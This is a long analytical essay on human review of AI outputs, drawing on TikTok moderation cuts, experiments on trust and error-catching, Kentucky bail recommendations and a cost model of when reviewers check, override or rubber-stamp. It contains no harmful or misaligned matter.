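In London, TikTok announced job cuts on 22 August 2025, a week before moderators were due to vote on forming a union. About 400 of them lost their jobs before Christmas, according to TechRepublic's *TikTok Faces Legal Action in UK as Dismissed Staff Allege 'Union Busting'* (2026). Some have taken legal action, alleging that the company dismissed them for organising. Four former quality analysts brought a second case over TikTok's decision to replace their team with "AI Data Operations Specialists". Foxglove says the new job was almost identical and no union member who applied got it. TikTok has called the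 moderators' claims baseless and described the changes as part of a global reorganisation.

The cuts continued in 2026. In July, The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026) reported job losses in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe. In August, TikTok began offering redundancy agreements in Dublin, where it planned to add 320 posts but have about 300 fewer workers overall, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026). The same month, it announced that it would close its Nashville office and cut 250 jobs, including moderation jobs, from 5 October, according to Hutchinson's *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees* (2026). Meta also plans to rely less on outside moderation companies.

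TikTok argues that automation makes users safer. In a letter to a committee of British MPs dated 7 November 2025, it wrote that the evidence suggested its changes would make moderation faster and more effective. According to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs' concerns over AI moderation* (2025), the MPs replied that TikTok had shared neither the data nor the risk assessment behind this claim. TikTok pointed to its quarterly statistics, in which over 99% of the violating content it removed came down before anyone reported it and more than 90% before anyone viewed it. These figures show that removal is fast, but not how many innocent posts the software removed or how many harmful ones it missed.

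Automation also spares moderators some very disturbing material. At one consultancy, doctors diagnosed 140 former moderators with severe post-traumatic stress disorder, according to RMIT. Meta says it will keep human reviewers while using AI for work such as repetitive reviews of graphic content. Moderators could welcome seeing less of this material and still resent losing their jobs.

Some moderators distrust the software too. One told Wootton-Cane that TikTok's AI makes mistakes "all the time". He said that a model meant to find guns flags fingers held in the shape of a gun, that one meant to find blood flags stains on a wall, and that the AI often misses the emojis people use to get around the rules. This evidence comes from interviews with people in a dispute with their employer, and it doesn't establish an error rate. But seeing these mistakes, unlike seeing a colleague lose their job,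 gives a moderator a good reason to check the next gun flag carefully.

### An experiment with wrong labels

The best evidence on how working moderators respond to wrong labels comes from an experiment by Calabrese and colleagues, in which 25 Snapchat moderators each judged 2,400 text posts, 800 in each of three settings. In the first setting, the moderators saw only the post. In the second, they also saw a general description of the rule it supposedly broke. In the third, the display highlighted the offending phrases and labelled the role of each, such as the target of the abuse or a dehumanising comparison.

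The explanations imitated the output of an imperfect model. Each setting had 800 posts, 80 of which broke no rule. The two settings with explanations presented those 80 as violations and gave the wrong explanation for another 80 that did break a rule. The researchers edited the false explanations to make them plausible because they feared that obvious mistakes would lead moderators to ignore all the explanations.

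Neither kind of explanation significantly changed the moderators' accuracy, even on the innocent posts or the posts with wrong explanations. But the highlighted phrases made them 7.4% faster, saving 1.34 seconds on an average of about 18. Afterwards, 60% said they had used the highlights consistently, compared with 8% for the general descriptions, which most consulted only when in doubt.

The result on innocent posts matters more than overall accuracy. Nine in ten posts broke the rules, so a moderator who upheld every flag would have scored 90%, while the actual moderators scored between 73% and 92% without explanations. Twenty-five moderators each judged 80 innocent posts per setting, and those 2,000 judgements are probably enough to detect a change of three or four percentage points in the average. But if a few moderators had followed the labels blindly and a few others had rejected them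 out of hostility, their effects on the average could have cancelled out.

The researchers also judged accuracy against crowdworkers' labels in a public dataset, whereas platforms treat professional moderators' decisions as the truth. Crowdworkers are people hired online for small tasks, and some of the recorded mistakes may be errors in their labels. The experiment didn't measure trust or resentment.

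### Shortcuts under pressure

Moderators in India seem to have behaved differently. In August 2025 the University of Queensland publicised research showing that moderators choose whichever action takes the least time and rely on automated tools. The study, *To let content be or not be* by Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, appeared online in *New Media & Society* in June 2025. It draws on in-depth interviews with 16 moderators, and the researchers also watched some of them work by screen sharing.

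One 28-year-old moderator needed two steps to remove a post or end a live stream, but four to reduce a post's visibility. She said she would never recommend reducing visibility because it took too long. According to the university's summary, moderators on some platforms tended to remove posts that called for reduced visibility. According to the researchers' own article, this moderator skipped them, so impersonations, for example, often stayed up until a colleague intervened. Avoiding the slower option can therefore lead to too much removal or too little, depending on whether the moderator removes the post or skips it.

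The researchers also watched the moderator with the yellow highlights rubber-stamp the tool's flags, deleting flagged words without considering the context. Chatterjee and colleagues write that moderators under tight deadlines frequently follow the tools' cues this mechanically. Interviews with 16 people can show that this happens and suggest why, but they can't measure how common it is or how many innocent posts are removed as a result.

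Speed alone probably doesn't explain the contrast with Snapchat, whose moderators spent about as long on each post, although those posts were short texts. The Indian moderators had other reasons to follow the software. One was explicitly told to, and another's work group was told that members who couldn't meet their targets could leave. These reasons apply even to moderators who despise the software, if they need the job.

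### What appeals reveal

Platforms' published figures on how often they reverse decisions after an appeal seem to conflict. TikTok (2026) says it restored fewer than 5% of the videos it removed worldwide between October and December 2025. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms in the EU overturned about 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested through the platforms' own systems. The Digital Services Act is the EU law that gives users this right of appeal.

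The percentages measure different things. If a platform removes 1,000 videos, receives 100 appeals and restores 30 videos, it has restored 3% of the removed videos and granted 30% of the appeals. The 3% figure understates the error rate because wrong removals that nobody appealed are counted as correct. The 30% figure overstates it because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case.

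TikTok reports that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct", according to Social Media Today. Even if that figure is right, applying the remaining 2.4% to the roughly 182 million videos that automation removed in the second quarter of 2026 would give more than four million doubtful removals.

None of these figures shows how moderators treat the classifier. People made some of the contested decisions, and the totals don't separate those from automated ones. To the extent that moderators decided the appeals, a 30% reversal rate suggests that they weren't upholding nearly every decision, but it doesn't show whether they restored the right posts. More data may become available, since Meta, X and TikTok have lost a court challenge to demands by Ofcom, the British regulator, for moderation data, as Law360 reported in *Meta, X, TikTok Lose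 Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*. That data would show how moderators treat the classifier only if it linked the software's label, the moderator's decision and an independent judgement of the same post.

### A study that would test resentment

No published study seems to have tested whether resentful moderators reject or approve the software's flags indiscriminately, or still catch its mistakes. The unions document anger and the Snapchat experiment measures decisions, but nobody has measured both in the same people.

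Researchers could test whether resentful moderators treat a classifier's decisions differently by adding a questionnaire to an experiment like the one at Snapchat. The questionnaire would ask moderators how accurate they think the classifier is and, separately, how they feel about it and about the managers who introduced it. The moderators would then judge posts with right and wrong labels, mixed into their normal queue, and experts who hadn't seen the labels would supply the correct answers. How often each moderator corrected wrong labels and overrode right ones would show whether the more resentful moderators tend to override labels indiscriminately, accept them without checking or check them more closely.

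Twenty-five moderators would be too few. The researchers would need about 85 to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.3 between resentment and catch rate. They would also have to compare moderators with similar workloads, because a site's harsh targets may cause both resentment and careless work.

Researchers could get better evidence that resentment was the cause by testing moderators before and after an announcement of job cuts and comparing them with moderators at a site with no cuts. But the announcement would also make people afraid of dismissal, so they might hide their hostility by agreeing with the software. To account for this, the researchers could promise in a randomly chosen half of the sessions that the employer would never see the answers. If resentful moderators rejected good flags only in those sessions, it would mean that fear of a bad score normally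 restrains them.

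## Does distrust itself make oversight worse?

The studies of hospitals, courts and moderation can't show whether reviewers who distrust an AI system oversee it badly, because none of them measured both a reviewer's distrust and the accuracy of the same reviewer's overrides.

The claim is that distrust alone would make a reviewer worse at telling a system's wrong outputs from its right ones, even if the outputs, the time available, the reviewer's skill and the penalties for mistakes stayed the same. The reviewer's d′, which measures this ability, would fall, and in the extreme case the reviewer would override every output.

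A weaker claim is that a distrustful reviewer is just as discerning but needs less evidence before overriding the AI. This can still do harm. In the earlier worked example, reviewer D left twice as many errors as reviewer C, who was equally discerning.

To test either claim properly, researchers would have to change how much people distrust a system, confirm that the change worked, and then show those people both right and wrong outputs. Few studies come close to this.

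### Other explanations for bad oversight

A reviewer may distrust a system and oversee it badly without the distrust being the cause. At least six other explanations are plausible.

| Explanation | How it could pass for distrust | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | The reviewer stops reading after too many irrelevant outputs | Responses that were good at first and then declined |
| An inaccurate tool | The reviewer rejects most outputs because most are wrong | Overrides that are mostly right, and become rarer when the tool improves |
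| Lack of time | The reviewer decides without checking | Better decisions by the same reviewer when given longer |
| Fear of blame | The reviewer picks whichever decision is easier to defend | Overrides that change with public attention, as before an election |
| Different goals | The reviewer rejects accurate outputs to serve another aim | Overrides that follow a pattern, such as leniency towards the young |
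| A tool with nothing useful to say | The reviewer ignores the output | People who trust similar tools ignore this one too |

The same conditions can cause both distrust and bad oversight, so a correlation between the two proves little. Doctors who receive mostly false alerts, for example, will distrust the alerts and dismiss most of them. Bad oversight can also cause distrust. A reviewer who clicks through everything for lack of time may later decide that the system's output was never worth reading. High override rates in hospitals and courts fit any of these explanations.

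### Sceptics who caught more errors

The best evidence against the claim comes from a large online experiment. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 American crowdworkers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' reports on their greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw ten tables, each with a figure attributed to the AI, such as 533 tonnes for a certain type of emissions in 2020, and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the AI's answers themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

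The experiment randomly varied three things. The AI's first three answers were either all right or all wrong. Some participants had to correct any figure they rejected, while others only had to reject it. Half were told that the most accurate tenth would win a bonus of £0.75. Only the AI's last seven answers counted towards the results, and four of those were wrong.

A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with less favourable attitudes caught more of the AI's errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more of its correct figures. The bonus had no consistent effect. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reported the same pattern in the final version, published in the *Harvard Data Science Review*.

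*Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that people whose liking for AI was at or above the median had 38% higher odds of missing an error than people below it, and 11% lower odds of rejecting a correct figure. If a sceptic missed 30 of 100 wrong figures and rejected 35 of 100 correct ones, a comparable enthusiast would miss about 37 and reject about 32.

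The sceptics' advantage seems to come from more than a readiness to reject figures. If they had merely needed less evidence to reject a figure, the log-odds of rejecting wrong figures and of rejecting right ones should have differed between the groups by about the same amount. The differences were 0.323 for wrong figures and 0.117 for right ones. The gap of 0.206 is a little over twice its standard error if we treat the two estimates as independent. In the example, the sceptic's d′ is 0.91 and the enthusiast's is 0.78, a small difference in the opposite direction from the one the claim predicts.

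Whether the sceptics' decisions also led to fewer errors depends on how often the AI was wrong. More than half of the scored figures were wrong, which is unusual for a working system and favours people who catch errors. If the two people in the example kept the same habits, the sceptic would leave fewer errors than the enthusiast only when the AI was wrong more than about a quarter of the time. With 100 wrong figures out of 1,000, the sceptic would leave about 345 errors and the enthusiast about 329. Both would do much worse than the AI alone, which would leave 100, partly because the task was hard for people without training. In one table, only 21% recognised that the AI's figure was right, because that required knowing two different ways of counting emissions from electricity.

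The study did not assign attitudes at random, so the sceptics may simply have been more careful people. The statistical model adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task, but not for education or skill with figures. The paper calls attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, but in the dissertation's model, time on the task and some demographic differences had larger coefficients. The fastest quarter of participants missed far more errors than everyone else, a difference nearly twice that between sceptics and enthusiasts. Effort also mattered, as people who had to type in the right figure rejected fewer of the AI's answers than people who didn't.

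The questionnaire covered AI and automation in general, so it didn't measure how much participants distrusted this particular AI. Someone could have scored low because they resented automation's effect on jobs, even if they thought automation was accurate. The experiment therefore shows that people with a negative view of AI can review it well, but not that distrust made them better at it.

### Teachers and an AI's harsh marks

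*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers that is often cited as evidence that distrust doesn't help. Each teacher saw a student's exercise in their own subject, with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so teachers could easily see that the suggested mark was wrong. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, which made the suggestion too harsh, and others saw work that deserved 2, which made it too lenient. The researchers told half the teachers that the suggested mark came from a colleague and the other half that it came from an AI, then asked what mark they would give.

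| Suggested mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance from the fair mark, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.384 | 1.584 | +0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
| Too lenient | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark more when they thought a colleague, rather than an AI, had given it. The error left after correction was about 22% larger under the AI label. The label made no significant difference for lenient marks.

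These teachers rated the AI marker below the colleague for both harsh and lenient marks, and on average they were slightly unwilling to let AI do any grading (−1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5). Megalokonomou concluded in an interview that distrust "didn't make them more vigilant; if anything, it went the other way" (Dolan, 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*).

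That conclusion goes beyond what the experiment can show. The researchers randomised the label on the mark, not how much each teacher distrusted AI. Teachers also rated the supposed marker only after giving their own mark, and someone who had just raised a 5 to an 8 had good reason to think the marker incompetent. In explaining why teachers deferred, Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the gap for harsh marks to the AI label making the marker seem more able. That is hard to reconcile with their report that teachers in the same condition rated the AI as less able than the colleague.

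The teachers also never saw a correct suggestion, so they had no chance to override one by mistake. The experiment therefore can't show whether distrustful teachers were worse at telling correct marks from incorrect ones. A teacher who ignored every AI mark on principle and used the checklist would have looked like a perfect reviewer.

The experiment does show that professionals with a poor opinion of an AI can still defer to it more than they would to a colleague. Their objections may explain why. About three-quarters of the written comments that expressed reservations were about moral or ethical blind spots, such as an AI's inability to consider illness, abuse or poverty at home. A teacher who thinks a machine can't understand a child's circumstances may still assume that it can count correct answers, and so see little reason to recheck its arithmetic.

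The extra deference to harsh AI marks was clearest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or were confident with technology. It was close to zero among teachers less confident with technology, which would fit the pattern among the crowdworkers. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* presents the younger, better-qualified and more confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. This claim is too strong, because the confidence intervals for some of the groups overlap, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution about the differences.

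### Judges who ignored a sentencing tool

Professionals can also ignore a tool altogether for reasons other than distrust. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 people in Pennsylvania's criminal courts, including 15 judges, about a risk assessment instrument the state introduced for sentencing in July 2020. The judges called it "useless", "worthless" and "a waste of time". Only two said they consulted it regularly, and neither could remember it ever affecting a decision.

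The instrument gives each defendant a score from 0 to 18 for the risk of being convicted again within three years of release. Judges never see the score. Instead, they see a box on the sentencing form that reads "Additional Information" if the risk is low or high and "NA" if it is in between. "Additional Information" is a suggestion to order a presentence report on the defendant's background, in the hope that the report will help identify people who could be given an alternative to prison.

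Pruss attributes the judges' indifference to three features of how the courts and the state's Sentencing Commission worked:

- Counties had settled habits about presentence reports. Some judges ordered them for every trial and others almost never did, and none wanted to change. In the two most populous counties the reports mostly contained facts that a judge could learn by talking to the defendant.
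- The Commission had weakened the tool. After years of objections from the public and from probation officers, it removed the most disputed features, including the display of the score itself.
- Judges had learned very little about it. The pandemic disrupted the training, and several judges didn't know where the recommendation appeared on the form. One was attending an online training session in the background during the interview.

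Her argument that distrust was secondary rests partly on the order in which judges raised their objections. Many doubted that a formula could capture a person's life, and some worried about racial bias, but they usually said so only after she asked about other concerns. This is weak evidence, since people don't necessarily give their real reasons first. She also interviewed only 17% of the judges she approached.

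A better argument is that even strong supporters of risk assessment mostly ignored the sentencing tool. Slightly more than half of the interviewed judges supported using such tools somewhere in the criminal process, and four strongly advocated other instruments. Only one of those four regularly consulted the sentencing tool, and it had never changed that judge's decisions about reports. More trust in risk scores would therefore probably not have made the other judges use it. Four judges is a very small group, but the Commission's own figures are consistent with the interviews, since judges did not order reports any more or less often after the tool was introduced.

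This is the clearest case of a tool that gives no useful information. The same two words appear for the safest defendants and the most dangerous, so a judge can't tell from them which kind of person is in court. Following the suggestion could also do harm, because a low-risk defendant might spend 60 days or more in jail waiting for a report. Ignoring such a message is therefore hardly a failure of oversight.

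Distrust did matter earlier, when members of the public and probation officers who distrusted the tool pressed the Commission to change it. The changes removed the information a judge might have used. Activists regarded this as a success because they had wanted to keep the scores out of sentencing.

### Aversion after a visible error

The argument that distrust makes oversight worse rests largely on research into algorithm aversion. In the 2015 experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, people could tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or to a human's, often their own. Those who had seen the model err were less willing to choose it, and they earned less by rejecting it because its forecasts were better.

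In these experiments, losing confidence in the model did lead to worse decisions. But people had to choose whether to use the model before seeing the forecasts that would count, so they couldn't accept its good forecasts and reject its bad ones. The experiments show that people rely less on an algorithm after seeing it fail, but not that they become worse at judging its outputs one at a time, which is what a reviewer does.

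Later research partly supports the original finding but also limits it. In their review, Beck and colleagues cite Jones-Jang and Park (2022) to support the view that people give an algorithm's failures disproportionate weight, and Turel and Kalhan (2023) to suggest that distrust can fade with experience. The order of events may matter too. Nourani and colleagues (2021) found that people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors as a result.

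The emissions experiment tested the effect of first impressions. People who first saw three wrong answers from the AI handled the next seven about as accurately, and overrode them about as often, as people who first saw three right ones. The researchers measured attitudes only beforehand, so they can't say whether the bad start didn't make people distrust the AI or did so without changing their decisions. But with nearly 2,800 participants, a large effect on decisions would have been hard to miss. Aversion after an error therefore can't be automatic, at least in a short task where people have the evidence in front of them.

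There is also evidence that experts make too little use of good advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which access to an AI's predictions didn't improve professional radiologists' performance on average, whereas access to more information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which could be due to distrust. But distrust doesn't explain why they also treated the predictions as statistically independent of their own information, when both were partly based on the same features of the image. So at least some of the loss came from poor reasoning about how to combine two sources, and a radiologist who trusted the AI more might still make that mistake.

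### Doubt that leads to checking

Doubt can lead a reviewer to check an AI's output or simply to reject it. A radiologist who doubts a haemorrhage flag may open last year's scan to see whether the flag is right. Another who doubts it just as much may dismiss it without checking. The second radiologist has only lowered the threshold for rejecting a flag. Doubt can raise d′, the reviewer's ability to tell correct flags from false ones, only if it leads to checking.

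The experiment that comes closest to separating the two is by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. They gave 400 people two logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to count by eye. People answered, saw advice from GPT-4o (a language model that was state of the art at the time), and answered again. The researchers gave good and bad advice at random. A control group saw the plain advice, while three other groups saw it in a form meant to make them less credulous:

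- a fixed sentence after the advice, reminding them to verify it
- coloured highlighting on the words the model was least sure of
- the model's reasoning without its final answer, which people had to work out for themselves

Bo and colleagues looked only at cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. They divided the share of good advice people followed by the share of bad advice they followed. A ratio of 1 means people were equally likely to follow good and bad advice, as someone who rejects all advice or accepts all of it would be.

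On the LSAT questions, highlighting and hiding the final answer both made people significantly more likely to reject bad advice. People in these groups also tended to follow less of the good advice, though that drop wasn't statistically significant. Only the reminder to verify significantly improved the ratio, because people who saw it followed more of the good advice and less of the bad. On the jars, no version improved the ratio. Highlighting significantly reduced how often people fully adopted good estimates, and hiding the final answer led more people to ignore good estimates entirely.

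This is the best evidence that making people doubt an AI can lead them to reject correct advice. The reason may be that people had no way to check the advice about the jars. Someone who is reminded to verify an answer to an LSAT question can reread the question and find the flaw in the argument. Nobody can verify the number of chickpeas in a photograph of a jar, because most are hidden. Doubting the AI's estimate could only make people stick to their own guesses, which were off by about 46% on average. This explanation is a guess made after seeing the results, and the experiment compared only two tasks, with two questions each.

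Here too, people's behaviour did not match their attitudes. Highlighting worsened their opinion of the advice, but of the three versions it changed their reliance on it the least. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the reminder may also lose its effect, because people learn to ignore a warning that appears every time.

Whether a doubtful person can check an AI usefully also depends on what they know. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), the undergraduates who accepted an AI's good programming advice and rejected its bad advice tended to know more about programming (correlation 0.37), enjoy demanding thought more (0.37), and be more confident in their programming ability (0.33). The correlations are moderate, and one reported significance level implies a sample of only about 50.

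Teaching people to question AI has had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school students used a language model in a science task, at least in the short term. It recommends teaching practical habits of checking as well as facts about how AI works. A short AI literacy lesson that Puppart and Aru tested in 2025 did not reduce over-reliance. Megalokonomou told Monash Business School that it isn't enough "to just tell people AI can be wrong".

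### Is resentment different?

None of the experiments above measured resentment separately from distrust, but the Pennsylvania interviews contain some signs of it. One judge opened the conversation by announcing that they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Nine said that judges don't like being told what to do, though each attributed this to other judges. Some were hostile to any limit on their discretion, including the state's sentencing guidelines. Yet with few exceptions the judges said they complied with those guidelines, so hostility to a rule did not reliably lead them to depart from it.

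Pruss also describes fieldwork by Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin in which police officers and legal professionals feared that predictive tools would be used to monitor their performance and limit their discretion. Some stalled, and others made the data useless. Corrupting the data is worse than a bad override because it makes the system less accurate in later cases and gives the next reviewer more errors to find.

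### How much of the claim survives?

There is little evidence that distrust makes reviewers worse at telling wrong outputs from right ones. The one large experiment that measured attitudes in advance found slight evidence of the opposite. It is more plausible that distrust leads reviewers to reject some correct outputs. People often rely less on an algorithm after seeing it fail, and some attempts to make them cautious have led them to reject good advice. Whether that loss is acceptable depends, as it did for reviewer D, on how often the system is right and how much harm a missed error does.

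The evidence against the strong claim comes from unusually favourable conditions. The crowdworkers had the company's own table on the screen, so a distrustful participant could settle the matter by reading it. Much real oversight doesn't allow this. A bail judge who doubts a risk score can't look up whether the defendant will come back to court, and a moderator with 19 seconds for a post can't investigate its context. If doubt is useful mainly because it makes people check, it should do more harm in jobs where they can't. No experiment has yet tested this by giving equally distrustful reviewers different chances to check.

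## What decides whether a reviewer rejects everything, approves everything or works around the system?

Reviewers who distrust a system equally can still treat its outputs in opposite ways, because their choices also depend on the consequences they face. Checking an output takes time, overriding it may mean paperwork or an argument with a manager, and approving it can bring blame if it turns out to be wrong. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how these consequences can lead equally distrustful reviewers to check carefully, override everything or rubber-stamp.

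### A model of the reviewer's costs

Suppose a reviewer believes that an output is wrong with probability q. Passing a wrong output would feel like a loss of L, and rejecting a correct one like a loss of m. Overriding costs k in paperwork or friction, and checking costs c in time and effort. A check always reveals the truth, so a reviewer who checks overrides only the wrong outputs. The expected costs are:

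approve = qL

override without checking = k + (1 − q)m

check first = c + qk

The reviewer picks the option with the lowest expected loss. Let L = 10, m = 5 and q = 0.6, so the reviewer thinks the system is wrong more often than right.

| | Approve | Override | Check first | Reviewer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check (c = 2), easy to override (k = 1) | 6 | 3 | 2.6 | Checks |
| Hard to check (c = 4), easy to override (k = 1) | 6 | 3 | 4.6 | Rejects everything |
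| Hard to check (c = 4), hard to override (k = 5) | 6 | 7 | 7 | Approves everything |

In the radiology example, the first radiologist can open last year's scan with one click. The second has to request it from another hospital, and so rejects every flag, including the correct ones. The third also has to justify each override to the head of department, and approves every flag while still believing most are wrong. A content moderator whose quality score rewards agreement with the classifier is in a similar position to the third radiologist.

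Checking is the best choice only if c is less than both q(L − k), which is what a check saves compared with approving, and (1 − q)(k + m), which is what it saves compared with overriding. At the costs in the first row, a reviewer approves everything if q is below 22%, checks if it is between 22% and 67%, and rejects everything if it is above 67%. More distrust can therefore improve a review up to a point and then make it worse. At the costs in the second row, reviewers never check. They approve everything if q is below 40% and reject everything if it is above 40%.

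The loss from missing an error, L, does not affect the choice between overriding and checking, so threatening the second reviewer with more blame for missed errors would make approval less attractive without making the reviewer check anything. Doubling m, the loss from a wrong rejection, would make the reviewer check, because the loss from overriding would then be 5, while the loss from checking would still be 4.6.

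Reviewers have less reason to check a reliable system. If only one output in ten is wrong and the reviewer knows it, L has to exceed 21 before checking is worthwhile at the costs in the first row. If one in a hundred is wrong, L has to exceed 201. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites work by Bastani and Cachon on employment contracts, which similarly concluded that a more reliable AI can make it harder to give people a reason to stay vigilant. In Qi and Wang's own model, workers who underrate an AI put more effort into each project and complete fewer projects. This resembles the range in which distrust leads to checking, though the model concerns how people divide their effort, not whether they reject outputs unread.

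Resentment could change the model's costs in at least two ways. A reviewer who enjoys saying no has a lower k, possibly a negative one. Even if they thought only 10% of outputs were wrong, they would reject all of them if the satisfaction were worth more than 3.5 points. A resentful reviewer might instead care less about the organisation's mistakes, which would lower both L and m. With L = 2, m = 1 and the other costs from the first row, a reviewer who thinks 60% of outputs are wrong approves them all. Knowing that a reviewer is resentful therefore isn't enough to predict whether they will reject too much or approve too much.

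The model leaves out a lot, including habit and a sense of duty. It also assumes that checks never fail and that all outputs look equally suspicious. In practice neither is true, so most people would check some outputs more carefully than others, and their behaviour would be less all-or-nothing. The model also keeps q fixed, although a reviewer who checks outputs learns how good the system is, and one who never checks may go on believing that 60% are wrong. Qi and Wang mention an analysis by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which people supervising a machine can fail to discover whether it is better than they are, for roughly this reason.

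### Who takes the blame?

L and m account for blame because they measure how bad a mistake feels to the reviewer, regardless of the harm it does to anyone else. They are very unequal in bail decisions because, as McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, a mistake is visible only if the judge releases someone who then misbehaves. Suppose m is therefore zero for a judge considering a recommendation to release. With L = 10 and k = 1, the judge loses 1 by overriding and expects to lose 10q by approving. The judge would therefore detain anyone with more than a 10% chance of misconduct, even if they agreed with the tool about every defendant's risk.

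Albright separated the effect of a recommendation on such a decision from the effect of the prediction behind it. Kentucky's bail judges decided over the telephone, usually within a few minutes, after a court employee described the defendant. From March 2011 the employee could also report a risk level of low, moderate or high, based on a score from 0 to 24. On 8 June 2011 a new law began to recommend release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, which was about 90% of cases. The scoring method stayed the same. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk", so the rules made overriding it easy.

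After the law took effect, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31% among low- and moderate-risk defendants. There was no similar rise among high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. Judges could already hear the risk level before the law, so the rise suggests that recommendations affect decisions by more than conveying a prediction. The study covers about 131,000 cases and excludes offences for which the same law told police to stop making arrests.

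The law also obliged judges to consider the risk level, which some had probably ignored before, so part of the rise could be due to new information. To account for this, Albright first compared defendants just below and just above the cutoff for high risk, and used a different cutoff to estimate that judges had already used the risk levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions for these borderline defendants by 30–40%. Albright then looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had a score of zero. Judges could tell that these people were low-risk without any tool, yet their rate of release without money bail also rose by about 15 points, from 66%.

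Albright's explanation is that the recommendation let judges shift blame to the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime. In the model, this is a fall in L. If L falls from 10 to 4 for the reviewer in the second row of the table, the penalty for approving is 2.4 and the penalty for overriding is still 3. A reviewer who rejected everything now approves everything, even though their opinion of the system hasn't changed.

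The evidence that recommendations change decisions is strong, although the data cover less than three months before the law. The evidence that judges follow them to avoid blame is weaker, because nobody measured what judges feared. Judges may instead have thought they ought to do what the legislature asked. Albright also cites a theory that a recommendation can change what a decision-maker wants, as well as what they believe or risk. Anecdotes support the blame explanation. After someone released on low bail killed people, a Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for removal, partly because the bail had been inconsistent with the risk assessment.

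Whether a recommendation protects a reviewer from blame may depend on who backs it. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found in experiments that when a person and an AI share responsibility for a moral failure, people shift responsibility towards the person, even when they are that person. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people supervised a simulated autonomous drone through ten critical situations. Decision support that restricted their options made no difference to how responsible they held the AI or its developer. Reviewers may therefore find it hard to shift blame onto an algorithm. Kentucky's judges could blame a legislature, but a nurse reviewing a chatbot's advice has no obvious equivalent.

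*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone" to AI. In its example, a chatbot recommends a drug that is dangerous for the patient, and a nurse is blamed for not catching it. Elish developed the idea partly from aviation. In one accident, nothing the autopilot did counted as a malfunction under its certification, so only the pilot could be blamed, even though the main causes lay in how the pilot and the automation interacted.

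A reviewer's legal position may be better than it feels. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that someone who reviews 300 proposals from an AI system a day does not take on responsibility for them by approving them. It reads Article 14 of the AI Act as treating oversight as a safety control, and the GDPR as keeping accountability with the organisation. But it also notes that no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation behind an AI agent and the person who reviews it. The legal theory is therefore unlikely to reassure reviewers, and the model depends on the blame they expect. A reviewer who expects to be blamed for the system's failures and has no time to check its proposals has a good reason to reject everything they can reject without much trouble to themselves.

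### What happens when someone is watching?

Reviewers may also care how an approval or an override looks to other people. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, to sort blurred photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "oven". They made a choice, saw an AI's recommendation and could then switch to it. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time. A human resources specialist would score them, and a higher score gave them a better chance of a second job at twice the pay.

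Almog randomly varied whether the specialist saw only a worker's final accuracy or also how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. Everyone knew that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate the worker would be if they did the same task again.

| | AI use hidden | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when they disagreed with the AI | 64% | 56% |
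| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The workers whose AI use was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first choices, but those choices were no more accurate. Their additional rejections of the AI's recommendations were, in effect, random. Almog simulated the other workers rejecting an additional 14% of the recommendations they had accepted, chosen at random. In the simulation, the AI's help raised their accuracy by 20.4 points instead of 23.8, close to the actual gain of 20.3 points for the workers whose AI use was visible.

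Almog explains this with a threshold for switching to the AI's answer. A worker maximizes accuracy by switching whenever their confidence is below the AI's accuracy, κ. If they expect a penalty λ for relying on the AI, they switch only when their confidence is below κ − λ. With κ at 85% and λ at 10 points, a worker who is 80% sure keeps their own answer, although the AI's is more likely to be right.

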